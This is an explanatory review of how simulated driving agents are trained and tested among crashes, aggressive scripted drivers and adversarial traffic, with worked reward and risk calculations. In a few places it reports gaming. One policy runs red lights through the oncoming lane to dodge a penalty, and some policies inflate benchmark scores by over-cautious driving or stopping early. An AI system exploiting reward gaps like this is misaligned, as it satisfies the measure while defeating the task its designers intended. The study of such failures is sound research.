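# How driving agents trained in simulated traffic respond to crashes, aggressive drivers and other random events

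## What driving agents are and how simulated traffic trains them

A driving agent is a computer program that steers a car and sets its speed. Much of the research on these agents takes place in simulators, virtual road networks where the agent drives among other simulated cars. Crashes there hurt nobody, and researchers can make the other cars keep their lanes and brake gently, or have them crash, tailgate, run red lights and swerve into the agent's path. Researchers include such events in training in the hope that the agent will learn to drive more carefully, or at least to handle unexpected events better.

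Suppose two cars have collided on a road with two lanes in each direction, and the wreck blocks the right-hand lane. The agent's car approaches in that lane with another driver close behind. If it brakes hard, the tailgater may run into it. If it changes lanes, it needs a gap in the traffic on the left. It can slow down gently and wait, but it will eventually have to go round the wreck. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a widely used simulator of the same name, gives a similar predicament as a reason why city driving is hard: a pedestrian strays onto the road just as another car closes in from behind. The car the agent controls is called the ego vehicle, and all other road users make up the background traffic.

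### Policies and how they learn

An agent's policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into steering and speed commands. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a compact policy. Ten times a second, it receives the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the positions of up to 200 pieces of road, the agent's own speed and the next two waypoints on its route. It then picks one of seven accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles.

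That input has no marker for a wrecked vehicle, so a crashed car appears as a rectangle with a speed of zero, just like a car waiting at a red light. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that vehicles with overlapping outlines hardly ever appear in recorded driving, so a policy trained on recordings has had little chance to learn that such cars stay where they are.

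Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. The method's weakness appears when the policy has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a simple imitation planner that scored 86 out of 100 at forecasting the human driver's path, better than any rival planner they tried. It scored 54 in closed-loop simulation, where the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. Small errors took the car away from the recorded path and in some cases off the road. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula from 2000 that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, scored only 38 at forecasting but 77 in closed-loop simulation.

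Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy tries actions in the simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training then makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The total is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a safer driver than imitation does. In the baseline runs reported in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), the best imitation agent collided in 4.6 per cent of test scenes and the best reinforcement-learning agent in 4.9 per cent.

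### What the reward asks for

The reward defines the task, and its weights decide how much risk is worth taking. A simplified version of the one in Sisask and colleagues, with the weights at their highest settings and the smaller terms left out, looks like this at each time step:

reward = 0.25·W − (1 + 0.1v)·K − (1 + 0.1v)·B − 0.01·H

W is 1 when the car reaches a waypoint, K is 1 when it collides with another vehicle, B is 1 when it hits the road border, and H is 1 when it accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s². Each is 0 otherwise, and v is the speed in metres per second.

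An agent that hits the wreck at 10 m/s loses 2 points, as many as it earns from eight waypoints. Braking to a halt from that speed at the full 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 time steps, and loses it 0.25 points, as many as it earns from one waypoint. So the policy should brake unless the tailgater is too close to stop in time, because the formula also penalizes the agent for collisions that somebody else caused.

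Suppose that one waypoint lies beyond the wreck and that a collision at 5 m/s while going round it would lose the agent 1.5 points. Waiting leaves the score unchanged. Going round then gains points on average whenever the chance of a collision is below one in seven, which is a far higher risk than a sensible human driver would accept. With more waypoints beyond the wreck, the tolerable risk rises. Discounting also favours going sooner. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator and training system from the company Applied Intuition, sets the discount factor γ to 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a waypoint reached ten seconds later counts for about 37 per cent as much. A policy's boldness at an accident scene may therefore come from the reward weights as much as from anything it met in training.

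Policies also exploit gaps in the reward. The policy described by Sisask and colleagues sometimes ran a red light without penalty by moving into the oncoming lane, because the line that triggered the penalty crossed only the car's own lane.

### Two kinds of simulator

CARLA uses a commercial game engine to render the street as camera images, so a policy trained on those images must learn to detect cars as well as avoid them. Waymax and PufferDrive, the simulator that Sisask and colleagues adapted, instead represent traffic as objects with positions, sizes and speeds. This assumes perfect perception, with no car hidden behind a van and no false detections. That assumption widens the reality gap, which is the differences between simulation and real roads that can make a trained policy behave differently.

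Object-level simulators are faster than those that render images, and training on rare events requires that speed. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres on the harder streets of San Francisco. At 50 km/h, driving 800,000 kilometres takes 16,000 hours. Image-rendering simulators run at tens of frames per second, according to Wu and colleagues. At 30 frames per second, with each frame covering a tenth of a second of driving, one copy of such a simulator would need about seven months to cover that distance. PufferDrive, which advances some 745,000 cars by one time step every second on a server-grade graphics processor, would need about 13 minutes. A network learns next to nothing from one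 crash, so training would require many times that distance.

The 2017 CARLA experiments ran into this limit. Reinforcement learning did worse than both imitation learning and a conventional hand-built system. Dosovitskiy and colleagues considered the amount of training small and attributed this to the computation that realistic simulation requires. By contrast, Sisask and colleagues trained one of their policies on 630 years' worth of driving in 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor.

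Speed alone would still leave most of that experience uneventful. The other remedy is to plant the rare events on purpose.

### Four kinds of event

Static accident scenes are the simplest events to add to a simulation. Wu and colleagues place clusters of crashed cars on the road as a rear-end chain, a side-on collision or a scattered heap. These scenes test whether the policy can detect a lasting blockage and get past it.

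Drivers with random temperaments are harder to predict because the policy has to infer a driver's temperament from how the car moves. In the same system, simulated drivers switch between default, assertive and cautious modes, sometimes in the middle of an episode. Definitions of aggressive driving vary widely, so results for "aggressive traffic" from two studies may concern quite different behavior. An aggressive driver generally keeps short gaps, cuts in, speeds or ignores rules, but Hallgarten and colleagues use "assertive" more narrowly for drivers who do not react to the ego vehicle until it has fully merged into their lane.

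Whether an agent can respond to a sudden event, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian darting into the road, depends on timing. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test in which an overtaking car comes towards the ego vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. A designer can easily make such an event impossible to survive, in which case the test measures nothing. In the work of Hallgarten and colleagues, jaywalkers start to walk only when the ego vehicle approaches, so that it can always react, and they do so at places such as bus stops, where a driver might expect them.

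In an optimised attack, an algorithm searches for behaviour in the background traffic that makes the ego vehicle fail. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), for example, uses learned models of traffic as the attacker and trains a motion planner against them. Such events are adversarial because they depend on the weaknesses of the policy under attack. Random events are drawn by chance, regardless of those weaknesses, and crashes, drivers' temperaments and sudden actions are usually random in this sense. The distinction affects what a policy can learn, because an attack concentrates the difficulty that random events would spread more widely, possibly beyond what any driver could handle.

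A scenario is solvable if at least one possible policy could get through it safely, and hard scenes often are not solvable. Hallgarten and colleagues found 51 scenes in a standard test set where a leading planner scored below 60 per cent. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault: the ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared just ahead of it.

### The tests

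Four tests recur in the experiments. In the first, the CARLA routes, the agent's car drives a set course with staged hazards, among other cars that follow simple built-in rules. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the score as the percentage of the course completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision, red-light violation or other infraction.

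Dauner and colleagues drew the val14 test from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. It has 1,118 scenes in which the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. It falls, in most cases to zero, if the tested vehicle causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or fails to make progress.

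InterPlan, from Hallgarten and colleagues, adds wrecks, roadworks, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to 80 nuPlan scenes. The background cars yield early, yield late or mix the two. InterPlan keeps the nuPlan score but adds credit for completed lane changes and gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

Waymax starts each simulation from a short recorded scene. The other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Waymax separately measures collisions, departures from the road and progress relative to the human driver.

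How the other cars are controlled can change a test result more than the policy being tested does. Fu and colleagues trained one agent among IDM cars, which brake for it, and another among replayed cars, which do not. The IDM-trained agent collided in 6.5 per cent of scenes with IDM traffic and 25.2 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic. The agent trained among replayed cars collided in 8.7 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic. Some collisions with replayed traffic are not the agent's fault, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths even when the agent is in the way, but this was true for both agents. The most likely explanation, which Fu and colleagues also favour, is that the IDM-trained agent never learned to avoid other cars because the cars in its training braked for it.

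Such a comparison measures robustness, which is how well a policy maintains its performance when traffic or events differ from those in training. Researchers call the test zero-shot evaluation when the policy gets no further training beforehand.

### Measuring caution

Caution is how much progress a policy gives up to lower its risk. It shows in gaps, speed, braking and waiting. The collision rate doesn't measure it, because a parked car rarely causes a collision. In InterPlan's lane-change scenes, IDM and a more elaborate rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, avoided every collision but never reached the goal lane. At accident sites both scored zero. A version of IDM with a rule for changing lanes reached the goal lane in 52 per cent of the lane-change scenes and avoided collisions in 80 per cent, so it ranks below the other two planners on collision rate alone.

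Combined scores help only in part. The two planners still earned 61 or 62 points out of 100 in those lane-change scenes for driving smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy can also inflate its val14 score by driving too cautiously. Their own policy now leads InterPlan with 71 points, against 42 for PDM-Closed. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, its weakest component was progress, at 67, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was above 95.

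The organisers of the CARLA tests had to change their scoring formula because the old one could reward stopping early. Each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, which was 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*. A policy that hit four cars, evenly spaced along the route, would score 13 if it finished and 18 if it stopped halfway. Some entrants began to end their runs early on purpose, as CARLA reported when it announced new rules for March 2025. Under the new formula, the same policy scores 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping halfway.

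So at least three other measures should be reported with the collision rate. Progress, the distance the car covers, shows whether a policy avoids collisions by driving less. More progress is not always better, however, as one policy in Sisask and colleagues covered 162 per cent of the human driver's distance in Waymax scenes and collided in 2.2 per cent of them. Time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles would touch if both kept moving as they were, captures near misses, such as when the ego vehicle stops just short of a wreck. The rate of blocked episodes shows how often the car stops and never starts again. Sisask and colleagues found blocked episodes in 17 per cent of their CARLA scenarios. In some, the ego vehicle had pulled out to pass another car and met oncoming traffic; both drivers braked in time, but then neither gave way.

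Collision metrics also differ in which collisions they count. The nuPlan score penalises only collisions that its rules classify as the ego vehicle's fault, whereas Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles. If the car in the opening scene braked hard and the tailgater hit it, Waymax would record a collision, but nuPlan normally would not penalise it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether crashes and aggressive drivers in training make a policy more careful, more robust or merely slower. They are mathematical theory about rare and hostile events; experiments with scripted traffic, with traffic that itself learns, and with cars steered to cause a collision; trials on physical vehicles; and the record of driverless cars on public roads.

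## What theory predicts about rare and hostile events

Theorists model driving as a Markov decision process. Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, define one by four parts: the states the traffic can be in, the actions open to the agent, a transition rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Where chance plays a part, the transition rule gives probabilities. A policy π then has an expected return,

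J(π) = E[R],

where R is the discounted sum of rewards and E stands for the average over everything that chance and the other drivers might do. Because reinforcement learning maximises this average, a crash counts in proportion to how often it happens in training.

Suppose the ego vehicle comes up behind a slower car that is following a lorry. Staying behind earns 0 points and overtaking earns 2, but with probability p the slower car pulls out halfway through and causes a crash, which subtracts 100 points for a total of −98. Ignoring discounting, overtaking earns 2 − 100p points on average, so it is better than staying behind only if p is below 0.02. At p = 0.01 the average is +1, and the policy should overtake.

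### Event frequency and reweighting

Suppose the designers want the network to see more crashes and make the slower car pull out five times as often in training. With p at 0.05, overtaking is worth −3, so the agent learns to wait, which is the right policy for a road that dangerous. On a real road, where p is still 0.01, it gives up an average of one point each time it waits.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. A curriculum chooses training episodes by how much the agent can learn from them, which changes how often chance events occur in training. The shift is harmful when the agent has to act before it knows whether a chance event will happen. If the slower car always signalled before pulling out, the policy could learn to wait behind signalling cars and pass the rest, and the frequency of cut-ins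 would affect only how quickly it learned this.

Training at the real frequencies avoids the bias but, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out, it also rules out a curriculum. Reweighting avoids the bias and still allows a curriculum. The simulator keeps producing frequent cut-ins, but the training program multiplies each episode's contribution by the event's real probability divided by its probability in training. Cut-ins get a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and all other episodes get 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. This brings the average for overtaking back to +1. The extra cut-ins also make the estimate less noisy. The variance of a single episode's score (its average squared distance from the mean) falls from 99 to about 22, so the designers need less than a quarter as many episodes for the same precision.

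Not every system makes this correction. Nageshrao and colleagues at Ford store collisions in a separate memory and draw on it for their training batches, so collisions can make up a larger share of the training data than of the driving. Their published algorithm includes no reweighting. The omission does little harm if an action always leads to a crash, but it makes an action that only sometimes leads to one look worse than it is.

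Reweighting also requires the real value of p, which is hard to measure when the event is rare. An event that occurs on one trip in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in 10,000 trips. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, raise a more basic difficulty. A simulator can reproduce the real accident rate for one policy and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy may behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled. In the example, p may depend on how fast the ego vehicle approaches and how early it signals. If so, p changes as the policy changes, and no single value measured in advance will be correct throughout training.

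### Risk-averse objectives

Designers can also make a policy more cautious by changing what it maximises, without changing the simulated traffic. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

If p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of overtaking episodes consist of the 1 per cent that end in a crash and another 4 per cent that do not. Their average score is (1 × −98 + 4 × 2)/5 = −18. Waiting always scores 0, so a risk-averse agent waits where an ordinary agent would overtake.

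As long as p is smaller than α, the conditional value at risk of overtaking is 2 − 100p/α. Dividing p by α has the same effect as making cut-ins 1/α times as common. With p = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the result is −3, the same value overtaking had when the designers planted five times as many cut-ins. Someone watching the trained policy wait behind the slower car could not tell whether the risk measure or the extra cut-ins had made it cautious. At α = 0.05, the policy overtakes only if the chance of a crash is below one in 1,000 attempts, instead of one in 50.

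The two methods have different effects when there are several hazards. Planting cut-ins teaches the policy to handle cut-ins cautiously, whereas a risk-averse objective gives extra weight to whatever goes worst for the current policy. That can include hazards the designers did not think of, but only if they occur in the simulator. The risk-averse objective also uses data inefficiently, since at α = 0.05 most of the information comes from one episode in twenty.

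### Hidden temperament

So far the policy has treated all slower cars alike. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of drivers are aggressive and pull out with probability 0.1, while the others never do. The overall value of p is still 0.01. The ego vehicle cannot see a driver's temperament, but it can see how closely the slower car follows the lorry. Say that an aggressive driver tailgates with probability 0.5 and any other driver with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a tailgater is aggressive:

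(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Theorists call such a probability the agent's belief, and they call a decision process with hidden parts partially observable. Behind a tailgater, the chance of a cut-in is about 5.3 per cent and overtaking is worth −3.3. If the driver keeps a normal gap, the probability of aggression drops to about 0.055 and overtaking is worth +1.4. A policy that waits behind tailgaters and passes everyone else earns 1.31 points per encounter, compared with 1 for always overtaking and 0 for never overtaking. It still overtakes in about 90 per cent of encounters, and it halves the crash rate. Training with random temperaments therefore need not produce a policy that is cautious with everyone, provided that drivers' behaviour reveals their temperament and the policy can use that information.

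*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* describes an experiment in which a self-driving car had to cross a junction among cars that were either cooperative, slowing down for it, or aggressive, speeding through. A policy trained for the highest reward under one fixed setting of the other cars succeeded in only 49.6 per cent of trials across a range of settings. A second policy, rewarded for driving differently from the first, turned out slower and earned a lower average score. However, it succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials, or 95.4 per cent when its training also included situations that the faster policy had got into.

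The researchers then added a planner that discarded any assumption about the other drivers that was inconsistent with their speed. It simulated both policies under the remaining assumptions and chose the one less likely to fail. With the simpler version of the slow policy, the planner succeeded in 89.0 per cent of trials, hardly more than the slow policy alone, but it raised the average score from −1.50 to −1.38. Using the other drivers' speed in this way therefore brought a modest gain, mainly in progress, as the overtaking example would suggest.

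An agent that judges drivers by their behaviour is still affected by how common aggressive drivers were in training, because its belief starts from that frequency. If half the drivers in training were aggressive instead of a tenth, a driver who keeps a normal gap would still have a 34 per cent chance of being aggressive, and overtaking would be worth −1.4. The ideal policy for that training would therefore wait behind everybody. More observation would eventually correct the belief. If each look at the slower car were independent of the last, three sightings of a normal gap would make overtaking worthwhile again. Adding up this evidence requires memory, which a policy that receives only the current positions and speeds doesn't have.

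### The rarity problem

When rare events occur at their natural frequency, most training updates contain none. If each update averages over 1,000 episodes, an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes appears in about a tenth of the updates.

If p is one in 10,000 and the penalty for a crash is 30,000 points, overtaking is worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average, and the policy should wait. But if it overtakes in every episode, nine updates in ten contain no crash and put the value at +2, while an update with one crash puts it at −28. The average over many updates is right, but the policy drifts towards overtaking between crashes, and each crash then produces a large correction. Training programs often cap the size of an update to keep learning stable. A cap would shrink the corrections but not the drift, so the rarity of crashes can make a policy take more risks than it should.

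*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses its own overtaking example to show that a larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. To keep the probability of an accident below p, the penalty r has to be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return then grows roughly as pr², which is larger still. In this report's example, the crash penalty must exceed 2 million points for the policy to refuse to overtake when the risk of a crash is one in a million. The score of a single episode then has a standard deviation of about 2,000 points, while overtaking earns only 2. Training also needs 1/p episodes on average to encounter one accident.

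Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should come from outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy chooses goals, such as a target speed, a lane and which cars to let through, and a conventional planner finds a path that satisfies fixed safety limits. Nageshrao and colleagues similarly override an action if it would leave too small a gap. How cautiously such a car drives depends largely on those hand-written limits, and much less on how many crashes it experienced in training. But the argument for the limits is weaker when a simulator can insert events, because the 1/p episodes figure applies to training in which events occur at their natural frequency.

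Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give a more general result. They compare two estimates of the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the network's weights. One uses all the data, and the other sets everything except the rare critical events to zero. If the ordinary data cancel out on average, both estimates are correct on average. If gradients are also about as large in ordinary events as in critical ones, the estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of the other, where p is the probability of a critical event. For a probability of one in 10,000, that is a factor of 10,000. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they write the factor as 10^r, where r is minus the base-10 logarithm of p. They also note that the problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because there are fewer critical events to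 learn from.

The condition that ordinary data cancel out holds in Liu and Feng's example, where the learner is an attacker trying to cause crashes and learns nothing from uneventful driving. It fails for the overtaking car, because the uneventful episodes show that overtaking is worth 2 points. A policy trained on the crashes alone would never overtake. Methods that discard routine data therefore have to keep the data that show the rewards of driving. Dense reinforcement learning, for example, cuts out uneventful stretches, and advantage filtering drops samples whose outcome was close to the network's prediction.

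Training on near misses is another way to make up for the shortage of crashes. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). At one crash in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 100 near misses. In each, the car escaped a dangerous situation, so crashes and near misses together can teach the network which actions prevent a crash. With the reward used here, however, a near miss while overtaking still earns 2 points, so near misses alone would not teach the policy to avoid the danger unless the reward also penalised small gaps or short times to collision.

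### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces chance with an opponent. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, which introduces a training system called AlignADV, write the usual objective in a form equivalent to

max over θ, min over ψ, of E[J(π_θ, φ′)].

Here θ stands for the weights of the driving policy, ψ for the weights of the attacker, and φ′ for the traffic scenario after the attacker has altered it. The attacker alters scenarios to lower the policy's score, and the policy learns the behaviour that scores best in them. In the overtaking example, an unconstrained attacker makes the slower car pull out every time. Overtaking is then worth −98 and waiting is worth 0, so the policy never overtakes, regardless of how often real drivers pull out.

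Researchers therefore restrict the attacker. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, whose ideal attacker multiplies the probability of each behaviour in ordinary traffic by exp(−J/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes behaviour that hurts the ego vehicle more likely, and the effect is stronger at a lower temperature τ. Against a car that always overtakes, τ = 62 raises the probability of a cut-in from 1 to about 5 per cent, and τ = 20 raises it to 60 per cent. The temperature sets how cautious the driving agent becomes, much as the planted frequency and the risk level α did before.

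Mei and colleagues propose a different restriction, that the scenario must be solvable:

max over π of J(π, φ′) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the lowest score that counts as safe. Nobody can search through all possible policies, so a scripted expert drives each scenario, which is accepted if the expert completes at least 85 per cent of the route without a collision. Other scenario generators have similar aims. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for scenes in which a crash is physically avoidable but the policy under attack cannot avoid it, and *SaFeR* (2026) estimates the region in which a safe response still exists and keeps the attack inside it.

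Even if every scenario is solvable on its own, one policy may not be able to solve them all. Suppose that the ego vehicle has to pass a slower car whenever that is safe. Overtaking solves the episodes in which the car stays in its lane, and waiting solves those in which it pulls out. No single policy solves both kinds unless it has information that distinguishes them before the ego vehicle commits to overtaking. The expert in AlignADV has that information because it has access to the other vehicles' future paths. A policy without it may have to slow down for every car, so training only on solvable scenarios can still produce an overcautious policy. A fairer test of solvability would give the expert only what the policy can observe.

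### Do unsolvable crashes make a policy timid?

Mei and colleagues argue that in unsolvable scenarios the agent receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful and falls back on overly conservative driving. The failure to learn follows from the theory, but the overly conservative driving requires a further assumption.

Suppose again that p = 0.01 and the crash penalty is 100, but that in one episode in twenty the ego vehicle suffers a crash that no action can affect, for a score of −100. Overtaking is now worth 0.95 × 1 − 5 = −4.05 and waiting is worth −5. Both values are much lower than before, but overtaking is still better by 0.95. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2016 that, more generally, a term that does not depend on the agent's action adds nothing to the expected gradient.

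The disaster does add noise to the scores. The variance of an overtaking episode's score rises from 99 to about 579, and the score for waiting, which was constant before, now varies too. Training will therefore take longer to produce a policy that favors overtaking, and if it is too short, the policy may settle on either choice. If the agent can observe that the disaster is coming, the training program can remove much of this noise by subtracting the expected score for that state from the actual score.

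With a risk-averse objective, unavoidable crashes can make a policy less careful. At α = 0.05, they make up all of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so waiting and overtaking both have a conditional value at risk of −100. The objective then gives the policy no reason to avoid a cut-in.

Theory predicts timid driving if the chance of an unavoidable crash grows with time spent on the road. Suppose that finishing a journey earns 10 points and takes 100 seconds, and that each second of driving carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash that loses 100 points. The car then has a 9.5 per cent chance of crashing before it arrives, and the journey is worth about −0.5 points. A car that parks where nothing can hit it scores 0, so parking is better than driving at that speed. Driving faster is better still if the risk per second stays the same, because covering the route in 60 seconds would make the journey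 worth +3.6 points. This kind of hazard therefore rewards staying off the road or getting off it quickly, neither of which is what people usually mean by careful driving. Stopping loses its advantage if the simulated attackers hit parked cars as often as moving ones and every episode lasts equally long.

Designers can check for this before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that stands still with a gamble between a successful drive and one that crashes halfway. If success earns 10, a crash −10 and standing still −5, driving earns more on average than standing still unless three or more drives in four crash. At that break-even rate, a car on a 10-kilometre route crashes once every 8.3 kilometres on average. If crashes in training are more frequent than this and the policy cannot reduce them, it should learn to stand still.

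In the experiments by Mei and colleagues, the driving agents showed little sign of timidity. Agents trained against attacks without the solvability condition had a route completion of 75.7 per cent in normal traffic, compared with 73.7 per cent for agents trained on replayed recordings. The difference was about as large as the variation between training runs.

### Where traffic differs from a zero-sum game

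In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. The max-min objective treats traffic in this way, as if the slower car's driver profited from the crash. A real driver who pulls out usually wants to get past the lorry, and loses as much in a collision as anyone. Suppose that pulling out is worth 1 point to that driver if the ego vehicle makes room:

| | Slower car stays in its lane | Slower car pulls out |
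|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle keeps overtaking | ego +2, other 0 | ego −98, other −100 |
| Ego vehicle drops back | ego 0, other 0 | ego 0, other +1 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If the other driver expects the ego vehicle to keep going, they do better to stay in lane, and the ego vehicle can safely overtake. If they expect it to drop back, they do better to pull out, and the ego vehicle has to give way. A policy trained against an attacker that always pulls out learns to drop back every time. Once human drivers notice, they have a reason to pull out more often, so caution learned from simulated cut-ins could lead to more real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in 2017 that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

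Such training can also fail to teach a policy how to merge into dense traffic. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the ego vehicle has to persuade another driver to make room, and that even perfect predictions of the other cars' paths would not prevent the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot stops because every path seems blocked. The gap may open only after the ego vehicle starts to edge across. An attacker would close the gap instead, so a policy that had met only attackers would have no reason to try. Such training can also miss the value of signalling, which helps both drivers on the road, because revealing a plan to the opponent never helps in a zero-sum game.

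The max-min objective also assumes that the opponent knows the policy's weaknesses and targets them. Real drivers seldom do this, and they rarely coordinate to trap one car. In ADV-0, the attacker benefits from anything that lowers the ego vehicle's score, including delay and discomfort, so it can gain by blocking the road as well as by causing a crash.

A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the other drivers' motives are. A policy scores at least as well against every driver in a given set as it does against the worst attacker in that set, and this includes a driver who pulls out while looking at a phone. But the guarantee holds only if training found the worst attacker and the set covers how real drivers behave. A larger set protects against more drivers but usually reduces the agent's progress along its route.

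In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead base the limit on responsibility. A car hemmed in on all sides cannot guarantee its own safety, so they require only that a policy never cause an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. An attacker built on that principle could pull out carelessly but could not chase the ego vehicle across three lanes. They write that the model's numerical limits have to be settled in discussion with regulators.

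## Experiments with scripted random drivers and accident scenes

Scripted traffic offers the most direct test of these predictions. Programmers write rules for the other drivers, randomize the settings of those rules, and put wrecks or roadworks wherever they like. They can then train two policies, changing only whether such events occur in training, and compare them in the same test scenes. Only this kind of comparison isolates the events' effect on the policy. Few studies make it, because most also change the algorithm, the reward or the maps.

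### How to script an aggressive driver

Most scripted drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the car's highest acceleration. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in the time gap T, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on a comfortable braking rate b. If the real gap is shorter than s*, the expression in brackets is negative and the car brakes.

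Suppose v₀ is 30 m/s, s₀ is 2 metres and b is 2 m/s². An ordinary driver with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² settles 36 metres behind a car moving at a steady 20 m/s. Under the same formula, an aggressive driver with a time gap of 0.6 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s² settles 16 metres behind it. If both drivers are also travelling at 20 m/s and are 25 metres behind the car, the ordinary driver brakes at 0.8 m/s² while the aggressive one accelerates at 1.2 m/s². The higher maximum acceleration also makes the aggressive driver brake later, because it reduces the extra distance the formula allows for closing speed. When the gap is closing at 5 m/s, this allowance is 35 metres for the ordinary driver and 22 metres for the aggressive one.

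These settings determine how much room the ego vehicle has. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of the ordinary driver's gap at matching speed, it leaves about 15 metres behind it, and the follower brakes at 3.5 m/s². In the aggressive driver's gap it leaves about 5 metres, and the formula gives braking of 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A policy that trains among aggressive drivers has far fewer usable gaps.

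The formula doesn't include reaction time or lapses of attention, so even an aggressive driver who tailgates reacts instantly. It controls only speed, so many simulators add a second rule for changing lanes, called MOBIL. Under MOBIL, a car changes lanes only if there is room and the move lets traffic accelerate more overall. Drivers who follow both rules rarely make mistakes, so to produce crashes, programmers have to break the rules or place the wrecks by hand.

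### Early experiments

Rana and Malhi (2021), in *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, used highway-env, a simple simulator that shows cars as rectangles seen from above. The five tasks were changing lanes, overtaking on a two-way road, crossing an intersection, driving round a roundabout and making a U-turn. For the risky version of each task, they drew the other cars' acceleration and steering settings at random from a wider range, so that the cars no longer met the conditions of MOBIL, a lane-change model. They also added traffic in steps, from 50 to 150 cars in the lane-changing task and from 10 to 30 at the intersection.

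Each traffic level had one agent trained among risky drivers and a control agent trained among regular ones. Both were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. The agents could go left, go right, brake, accelerate or do nothing. After 3,072 episodes of training, both agents drove in risky and in regular traffic. The agents trained among risky drivers earned more reward on average in all five tasks. Their lead grew with the number of cars, although every agent earned less when the road was fuller.

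Because the two groups trained with the same amount of traffic, this design isolates the effect of the drivers' behaviour. The outcome measure is weaker because Rana and Malhi averaged the risky and regular tests together, so an agent could have improved in the traffic it trained in and got worse in regular traffic without this showing in the average. In theory, such a loss is expected when dangerous drivers are more common in training than in the test. The reward also combines speed with collisions, so either more careful or bolder driving could raise it. The 100 test runs in each group reduce the effect of chance in the test traffic but not in training, where it can be large. Rana and Malhi acknowledge that their random drivers do not necessarily behave like people.

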